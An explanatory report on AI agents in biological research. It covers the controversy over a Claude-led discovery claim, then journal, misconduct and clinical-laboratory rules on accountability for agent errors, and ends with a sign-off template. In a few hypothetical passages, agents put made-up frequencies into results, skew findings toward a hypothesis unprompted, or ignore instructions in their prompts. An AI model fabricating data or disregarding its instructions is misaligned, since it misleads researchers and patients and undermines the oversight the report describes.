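Mestre also asks what information the model already had. He told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. He gave CNN a fuller account for Hunt's *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here's why* (2026). According to Recul's summary of it, he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he considers Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work,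 and he says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic told the Times that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Nobody has published evidence that contradicts the denial. But user transcripts are only one way that knowledge could have reached the agents. According to Anthropic's announcement, a single team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments, so the model may have learned from its own developers what an interesting array looks like. That would be legitimate, but it would make the find less independent of human experts.

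Some of this is testable. Anthropic, or an outside group with access to the model, could try the following:

- Ask the model what lies beside the ART enzyme without giving it the DNA. A correct answer would show prior knowledge.
- Scramble the array in the file. An agent that still reports the repeats is relying on something other than the data.
- Plant a made-up array beside an unrelated gene. An agent that finds it can spot repeats without having learned about that particular case.
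- Repeat the whole search from the original prompt and count how often ART turns up. If it appears once in ten searches, luck played a large part.

Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence on the third point. They say that the session records show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and they trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. It is therefore plausible that the agent noticed the array without help. But the agent also had to decide that the array was worth reporting, and training could have influenced that decision.

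### Judgments that no test settled

The agents reduced 3,564 candidates to 19 reports, and people used those to decide which candidates deserved laboratory work. The other 3,545 candidates may include a better system, but they got no report, so the agents' decision about them was final in practice unless someone went back to look.

Whether a pattern is surprising is also a judgment, and it depends on what the observer already knows. According to Recul, the agent called the DNA beside the enzyme "spectacular", but the pattern would not have surprised Mestre. A model trained on thousands of CRISPR papers may also flag repeats more readily than oddities that have no famous precedent.

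People at Anthropic decided to publish after they had evidence of the RNAs but before they knew what the RNAs do. One advantage is that other laboratories can start work on ART now, whereas Mestre's team had kept its findings to itself for years. But Anthropic sells Claude and was introducing a new laboratory, so it had commercial reasons to announce early and to give the model the credit.

Several biologists think Anthropic had not yet reached the most important part of a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post in which the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. He wants AI companies to set a high standard for what counts as a discovery now, so that people will appreciate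 a fundamentally new mechanism when an AI does find one. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and do not show gene editing or a mechanism.

These objections are mainly about the word "discovery", but they also support leaving judgments of significance to people. Whether a result matters depends on what researchers in a field are trying to do and what they know but haven't published. Agents have poor access to both. Laboratory time is also scarce, and the people who use it bear the consequences of choosing which results to pursue.

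The opposing view is that agents already make some of these judgments. Yoon and colleagues point out that an ordinary pipeline sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities outside them. An expert therefore has to look through the results at the end, which takes too long for databases of billions of proteins. In the ART search, an agent did some of this review. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that this is a real shift, because the agent took a broad direction and used its own judgment about what mattered in the data. He added that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. The MIT Technology Review article, though critical, also describes narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few as legitimate scientific work.

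This one success shows that an agent can make such a judgment, but not how good its judgment is. Anthropic chose to present ART, and we would need to know what happened to the other 18 reports. It would also help to compare the agents with simpler software, since programs that find repeats in DNA have existed for decades. If one of these programs, run on the DNA beside all 200,000 enzymes, listed 30 arrays including ART, the agents added little. If it listed 5,000, the agents deserve credit for picking out ART, which was the hard part.

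It therefore seems too late to insist that only people should judge which candidates are interesting, at least in searches this large. People can still decide what to test and what to announce, and they can check the agents' choices. For example, specialists could rank the 19 reported candidates mixed with 19 picked at random from the rejected group, all written up in the same format, without knowing which are which. If they often prefer the rejected ones, the agents are discarding candidates that experts would want to see.

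### Wording a claim

MIT Technology Review complains that asking whether Claude itself made a discovery allows only two answers, breakthrough or bust. A team can avoid this by wording its announcement as follows:

1. Split the announcement, including its title, into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Write down the evidence for each claim and who produced it. If the only evidence is a resemblance to something else, present the claim as a question for the next experiment.
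3. Choose verbs that match the evidence. A sequence "contains" a pattern and cells "copy" it into RNA, but a system "edits" genes only after someone has watched it do so.
4. Limit the claim of novelty to the search behind it, with the date and the sources searched.
5. Say who chose the question, ran the search, picked the result and directed the follow-up. Use "autonomous" only for the steps that ran without people.
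6. Ask a specialist with no stake in the result which words they would remove, and whether they have seen the finding before.

For ART, this might give: "Claude agents searching for new reverse transcriptase systems flagged an array of repeats and a partner gene beside a known phage enzyme. Our scientists chose the enzyme family and directed the later analysis. We found no published description of this combination as of September 2026. Cells infected with one such phage copy the array into short RNAs. We do not know what the system does."

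## Who answers for an agent's result

Suppose an agent analyses the exome of a child with a heart defect and reports one variant as "likely pathogenic", meaning it probably causes disease. The variant is almost certainly harmless, because it is too common in the child's population to cause a rare and serious disease. The agent missed this because it chose a pipeline that filters only by overall frequency, and the variant is rare in the population database as a whole. A doctoral student ran the agent and the lab head approved the result, but neither checked the variant's frequency in the child's population.

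Who has to answer for the mistake depends on whether the variant appears in a paper or in the child's medical record.

### The variant in a paper

Journals hold authors responsible for an agent's result. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to the collection, analysis or interpretation of the data. They must also have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. An AI tool can't be an author because it can't take on that responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, takes the same position and holds authors fully responsible even for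 the parts of a manuscript that an AI tool produced.

If the student and the head of the laboratory are both authors, both answer for the variant. The other parties have much lighter duties:

| Party | What it could have done | What it answers for under research rules |
|---|---|---|
| User (the student) | Look up the variant in the child's population | The whole paper, as an author |
| Principal investigator (the head of the laboratory) | Require that check before approving the result | The whole paper, as an author |
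| Institution | Train staff and set rules for using agents | The integrity of its federally funded research, and its response to misconduct allegations |
| Maker of the tool | Make the user enter the patient's ancestry | Usually nothing |
| Model developer | Train the model to ask about ancestry | Usually nothing |
| Journal | Ask how the authors used AI, and find a reviewer who knows variant interpretation | Its own review of the paper, and any correction |

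Corpas and colleagues propose holding a skill's author responsible for it when researchers use it for exploration. They also note that ClawBio's skills carry disclaimers limiting their use to research and education.

The authorship rules are hard to apply when an agent does nearly everything. Under ICMJE's conditions, general supervision of a research group doesn't make someone an author. If an agent chose the question, analysed the data and drafted the paper, a person who only approved it might not qualify, and in that case the paper would have no eligible author. Someone who had tested the analysis and interpreted the results would have a much better claim to authorship. Crediting an agent with a discovery, as Anthropic did with ART, doesn't transfer any responsibility to the agent.

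### What authors have to disclose

ICMJE wants authors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and in the paper. The methods section should cover any AI used to collect data, analyse them or make figures, and the acknowledgements should cover help with writing. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* states that undisclosed use may require a correction and can count as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* states that editors should ask about AI use and bear in mind that authors may not admit to it.

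Readers can find the mistake in the child's exome only if the methods section names the database and states which frequency the filter used. A sentence such as "we used an AI agent" would satisfy some editors, but it wouldn't give readers that information. The US National Institutes of Health similarly tells researchers to describe how they used AI in the analysis, including methods for reproducing the work (NIH, 2026).

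Disclosing the use of AI also gives researchers only limited protection against misconduct allegations. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, issued guidance on generative AI in August 2026. According to the summary in University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, disclosure can help defend against an allegation, but a disclosed use of AI that departs from accepted practice may still be evidence of misconduct. Undisclosed use of AI to process data may be evidence of fabrication or falsification.

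### When a mistake becomes misconduct

The current US rule is HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), whose requirements have applied since January 1, 2026. It covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. Misconduct means fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (manipulating or omitting them so that the record is inaccurate) or plagiarism. eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, the online text of the rule, allows a finding of misconduct only if the conduct departs significantly from accepted practices in the field; the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly; and the evidence shows that the allegation is more likely true than not.

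Honest error is not misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after commenters said it didn't make the rule clearer, so institutions rely on guidance instead. ORI's *Honest Error* (2025) suggests asking whether other researchers could easily have made the same mistake, whether it was part of a pattern, and whether the person took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. If there are many errors, the committee can also check whether most of them moved the data towards the hypothesis.

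The misclassified variant would probably count as an honest error, because it is a single mistake of a familiar kind. Errors from an agent told to find the most compelling result could look worse, because they might all favour the hypothesis. ORI's *State of Mind* (2026) lists falsifications that all support one hypothesis as possible evidence of intent. The saved prompt and log would help show whether the researcher asked the agent to favour the hypothesis or the agent did so unprompted.

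Recklessness has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A person is reckless if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The institution has to show that the person knew of the risk in the particular circumstances. It isn't enough to show that they should have been more careful, or that they departed from accepted practice. The guidance doesn't discuss AI, but its test would probably apply to an agent's result as follows:

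| What happened before publication | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The team ran its usual checks but didn't realise that the pipeline used overall frequencies | Honest error |
| The team skipped its usual checks and knew of no specific problem | Poor practice, but not recklessness on that evidence alone |
| The principal investigator knew that the agent had put made-up frequencies into earlier runs, and published a new run containing them without looking | Possibly reckless |
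| The principal investigator told the agent to make up the frequencies | Intentional fabrication |

Publishing unchecked agent output can be reckless, but usually only if the researcher had a specific reason to expect invented or altered data. Knowing that agents often make mistakes is usually not enough, because mistakes are different from fabrication.

A committee might be stricter, for two reasons. First, NIH's reminder lists, among the situations it may consider, papers generated entirely by agents that may contain incorrect information, which goes further than the rule because the rule doesn't cover information that is merely incorrect. Second, there is a precedent, described in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. An epigenetics researcher named Sauer said he might have been the victim of sabotage, but in 2017 a judge concluded that, even if he was, he had been reckless because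 he failed to verify the data in several grant applications. However, the rule then in force didn't define recklessness, and under the new definition the judge would also have to find that Sauer knew of the risk.

Unfortunately, the definition favors researchers who never read the agent's log, because they are less likely to know of a specific risk. Institutions can reduce this advantage by requiring someone to read the log's warnings and sign for them. Spector-Bagdady argues in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* for setting standards in advance, because generative AI may increase unintentional fabrication and intent is hard to prove afterwards. Written standards would also give a committee a basis for judging departures.

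Good records protect an honest researcher. The institution has to prove misconduct, but according to the University of Arizona's summary, a researcher whose AI tool altered data has to prove the error was honest. That is difficult without the prompts, logs and intermediate files. The consulting firm Ankura points out in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* that ORI doesn't specify which AI records to keep, and that they may be scattered across personal devices and outside platforms. A laboratory should store its provenance records itself, since a chat history in a student's account may be gone by the time someone asks for it.

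Misconduct proceedings are a poor way to find wrong results. The US Office of Research Integrity reported only two misconduct cases in 2025 (Travis, *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*). Most errors that agents make will lead to a correction or a retraction rather than a misconduct finding, if anyone notices them.

### The variant in a patient's report

In a medical record, the same mistake could lead to years of unnecessary heart scans for the child and unnecessary tests for relatives, and it could end the search for the real cause. The mistake in the paper can contribute to similar harm for other patients, because other laboratories may cite the paper when they classify the variant. The journal therefore has a reason to correct the paper quickly, even though it has no role in the patient's report.

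The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) make one person, the director, responsible for a US clinical laboratory. The director must ensure that the chosen methods are good enough for patient care and that staff have adequately measured the methods' accuracy and precision. The laboratory may report patients' results only when the test system is working properly. eCFR's *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, which covers the most complex tests, allows the director to delegate tasks to people with the required qualifications, but the director remains responsible for those tasks. An agent is better understood as part of the test, which the laboratory has to validate. The director can't treat it as a member of staff because it has no such qualifications.

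The director therefore faces a stricter standard than the principal investigator. A misconduct committee asks what the investigator knew, but a CLIA inspector can ask whether the laboratory did the required work, so the director could be in breach over the child's variant without having seen the report.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared test unchanged must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of reportable results. A laboratory that modifies a test or builds its own must establish those figures itself before it reports any patient's result. The list in FindLaw's *Standard*, a 2025 copy of the same rule, also includes any other characteristic the test needs to perform properly. For variant classification, this arguably includes accuracy in each ancestry group the laboratory serves.

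Many US laboratories are also accredited by the College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose inspectors work from checklists. Newitt (2026) reports in *2025 checklist* that CAP now requires laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks before they cause harm. CAP intends laboratories to start this process when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow, and an agent that chooses pipelines would qualify as a new workflow. A team that listed the agent's risks beforehand might well have thought of patients from populations that the database covers poorly.

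### What the FDA and the EU regulate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic tests that companies sell, but it has mostly not regulated laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses itself. These include many genetic tests. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase in oversight of them. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA formally withdrew it that September. A laboratory can therefore use an agent in its own genetic test without FDA review, which leaves CLIA and accreditation as the main safeguards. Software that a company sells to laboratories for diagnosis can still need FDA clearance.

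The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the credibility of AI covers evidence about drugs, not diagnostic tests. It would apply if a drug company used an agent's analysis to select patients for a trial and relied on the trial for approval. The company would first define the question and the model's exact role. It would then rate the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be, and plan its tests to match that risk. A diagnostic laboratory could also use this method. Using an agent to classify the child's variant would rate as high-risk, because the classification largely determines the report and a wrong one could affect treatment for years.

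The European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation has applied since May 2022. It puts human genetic tests in class C, the second-highest risk class, so an outside body has to assess them before sale. Makers of class C tests already on the market under the old rules have until December 31, 2028, to comply, if they met earlier application deadlines. Hospitals may make tests for their own use without this assessment, under certain conditions. From December 31, 2030, they will also have to explain why no equivalent commercial test meets their patients' needs.

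The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in such products. Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, a law firm's review, explains that the Act applies directly in every member state and takes effect in phases. AI in a diagnostic product that needs outside assessment counts as high-risk. Its maker must provide automatic logs and design it so people can oversee it, and the organisation using it must assign that oversight to competent people. The Act originally set August 2, 2027, as the start date for these products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028. The Commission has also proposed changes to the rules on diagnostics. Laboratories should check the current text before relying on these dates.

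### A pipeline that can change with each patient

These rules all assume that a laboratory validates a procedure and then follows it. Corpas and colleagues argue that an agent's variable behaviour fits poorly with existing regulation of medical software, which was designed for fixed logic. An agent that makes six choices with three options each can assemble 729 pipelines, and no laboratory will validate them all.

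The laboratory could instead test the agent as a whole, but an average can hide a rare bad choice. Suppose that for 98% of patients the agent picks a pipeline that finds 99.5% of true variants, and for the other 2% it picks one that finds only 70%. It would find 98.9% overall, which looks acceptable, but one patient in 50 would get a poor test. In a validation with 60 patients, there is a 30% chance that the agent never picks the bad pipeline. The laboratory would need about 150 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer updates the model, the laboratory has to repeat the validation.

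The simplest answer is to keep the agent out of the patient's analysis. The agent can help design and test a pipeline, which the laboratory then locks, validates and runs as ordinary software. This is close to the clinical tier that Corpas and colleagues propose. They also want platforms to stop agents from using research-grade skills on patients unless someone explicitly overrides the block. A locked pipeline can't adapt to an unusual sample, but it can stop and pass the sample to a person, which is usually what a clinical laboratory would want.

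A less restrictive approach lets the agent choose from a few validated pipelines. The laboratory then also has to validate how the agent chooses, including in cases where no pipeline is suitable. If written rules can determine the choice, for instance from read length and sample type, an ordinary program can apply them more predictably than an agent.

Ang and colleagues propose a profile of decision rights, which states what an agent may decide about data, methods, parameters, statistics, execution, interpretation and reporting. They point out that an agent that can change a statistical model isn't necessarily authorised to do so. For a patient's report, the agent might be allowed to restart a failed program but not to change a database or a threshold. The software should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

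A replay mode would let an inspector reconstruct how the agent reached the child's result, but only after the laboratory had reported it. The FDA's predetermined change control plans let the maker of an AI device get approval in advance for specified updates and for how it will test them. This suits a model that is updated every few months better than an agent that builds a new pipeline for every patient. In February 2026, the laboratory medicine association ADLM asked Congress and federal agencies to modernise laboratory rules and adopt clear, risk-based limits for AI. Until the rules change, locking the pipeline is the only one of these options that fits easily within them.

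### Who should be accountable

The most familiar arrangement is for a named person to sign for every result. *Foundation AI Guidance* from CMS, the US agency that administers CLIA, applies this within the agency by making the people and teams who use AI responsible for its output, whichever model they use. New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) require the laboratory director to approve the validation of digital slide imaging. Signing gives someone a reason to check the result, and a geneticist who looked up the child's population would have caught the mistake.

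But signers won't catch errors if they lack the time to review an analysis or don't understand it. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, someone who signs 40 reports a day would need 20 hours. The reviews would get shorter, and the signer would take the blame for errors they could not realistically have found. Requiring a signature works only if the laboratory limits how much each person signs for, which means producing fewer results or paying for more reviewers.

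Another option is to make developers share the liability. The case for this is strongest when the developer can prevent an error more easily than users can. The maker of the frequency filter could add a compulsory ancestry field once, so that laboratories wouldn't have to remember the check on every run. The same applies to a skill that returns a normal report for an empty file. But only the laboratory knows how it collected its samples, so developer liability would do little to prevent swapped labels or a comparison confounded with batch.

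The EU is moving in this direction with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient won't have to prove that the maker was negligent, and when a product is very complex, a court may presume that it was defective. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who maintain a skill library would generally not be liable, but a company that built one of the library's skills into its product could be. The directive compensates people for harm such as injury, so a laboratory couldn't use it to recover the cost of a retraction. In the US, such claims depend mainly on state law, and courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product.

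Liability would probably raise prices, and some developers would respond by forbidding clinical use in their terms of use. Courts would also have to establish whether the fault lay in the model, the skill, the prompt or the data. That could take years, and the laboratory's own logs would be the main evidence.

The third model is an audit by an independent body. CLIA already requires a version of this by making directors enrol their laboratories in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends samples and grades the results. This can reveal a faulty tool or a weakness that the laboratory's staff have stopped noticing. It works less well for an agent that chooses its own pipeline, since the agent may process the test sample correctly and the next patient's sample differently.

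Auditors can also find missing procedures. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the US Department of Veterans Affairs trains clinicians to use chat tools but doesn't centrally evaluate their prompts or the output that could affect clinical decisions. Reviewing individual patients' records would not have shown this as clearly. But audits are slow, and a model can be replaced before one is finished. The inspector general's team had begun work by October 2025, when a government shutdown interrupted it, and published in June 2026. Auditors also check only a sample, so they would probably miss a single misclassified variant.

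In research, holding named people responsible is the best starting point, because nobody else knows the study well enough and few errors cause an injury that a court would compensate. Audits are worth the cost for widely used tools, where one fault can affect hundreds of papers. In patient care, the laboratory director should remain responsible, but that isn't enough when the fault is inside a commercial product the laboratory can't inspect. In that case, the developer should be liable for defects, and an outside body should test the locked pipeline.

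### A named person for each check

Having several people each sign for part of the work partly solves the problem of the overloaded signer. CLIA offers a model. It requires the laboratory director to set out each person's duties in writing, including which procedures they may perform and whether someone must review a result before the laboratory reports it. ICMJE expects authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts of a paper. The following template can record both kinds of responsibility. The laboratory replaces each role with one person's name before the agent starts, and that person signs and dates the entry when the check is complete.

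| Check | Person to name | What they sign for | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and plan | Principal investigator | The team fixed the question, prompt, primary outcome and standard of proof before the run | The agent has already seen the data reserved for the final test |
| Samples and input files | Person who handled the samples | Labels, batches and record counts match the laboratory's own records | Any label is in doubt |
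| Choice of tools | Analyst who did not run the agent | Each tool suits the genome version, platform, tissue and ancestry | Nobody knows whether a tool suits the data |
| Tests and statistics | Statistician | The log is complete, the samples are independent and the correction covers every test | Tests are missing from the log |
| Report against output | Second analyst | Every important number and gene traces to an output file, with no made-up values | A claim has no source |
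| Repeat run | Colleague outside the project | The replay gives the same result | The replay needs an unrecorded step |
| Known answers and controls | Analyst who set the pass mark | The agent passed on truth sets, planted signals and shuffled labels | A control fails |
| Independent evidence | Bench scientist or outside collaborator | The finding holds in data or an experiment that the agent did not use | The new data share the original's errors |
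| Biological meaning | Biologist who knows the system | The explanation fits the effect sizes and the controls | A value is impossible |
| Quality of review | Audit lead | Human and AI reviewers caught enough planted errors | The miss rate is unknown |
| Novelty and wording | Specialist with no stake in the result | The claims go no further than the evidence | The title claims more than the data show |
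| Disclosure and records | Corresponding author | The paper describes what the agent did, and the laboratory has saved the prompts and logs | The model or its version is unknown |

A patient's report needs four more entries:

| Check | Person to name | What they sign for | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Laboratory director | The locked pipeline met its accuracy targets for the patients it will serve | A patient falls outside the validated group |
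| Changes | Quality manager | No model, tool or database has changed since validation | An update arrives without a new test |
| Release | Qualified reviewer appointed by the director | The classification fits the patient's ancestry, symptoms and family history | The reviewer disagrees with the agent |
| Corrections | Clinical geneticist | Someone will tell the doctor and the family if the classification changes | The laboratory can't find the affected patients |

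In a small laboratory, one person can take several entries, but whoever ran the agent shouldn't sign for the choice of tools or for the comparison of the report with the output. Anyone who signs must have the authority to stop the work, even if the principal investigator wants to continue. For an early research lead, the first five entries may be enough. In the child's case, the analyst responsible for the choice of tools would have had to write down which population the frequency filter was meant for and compare that population with the child's.
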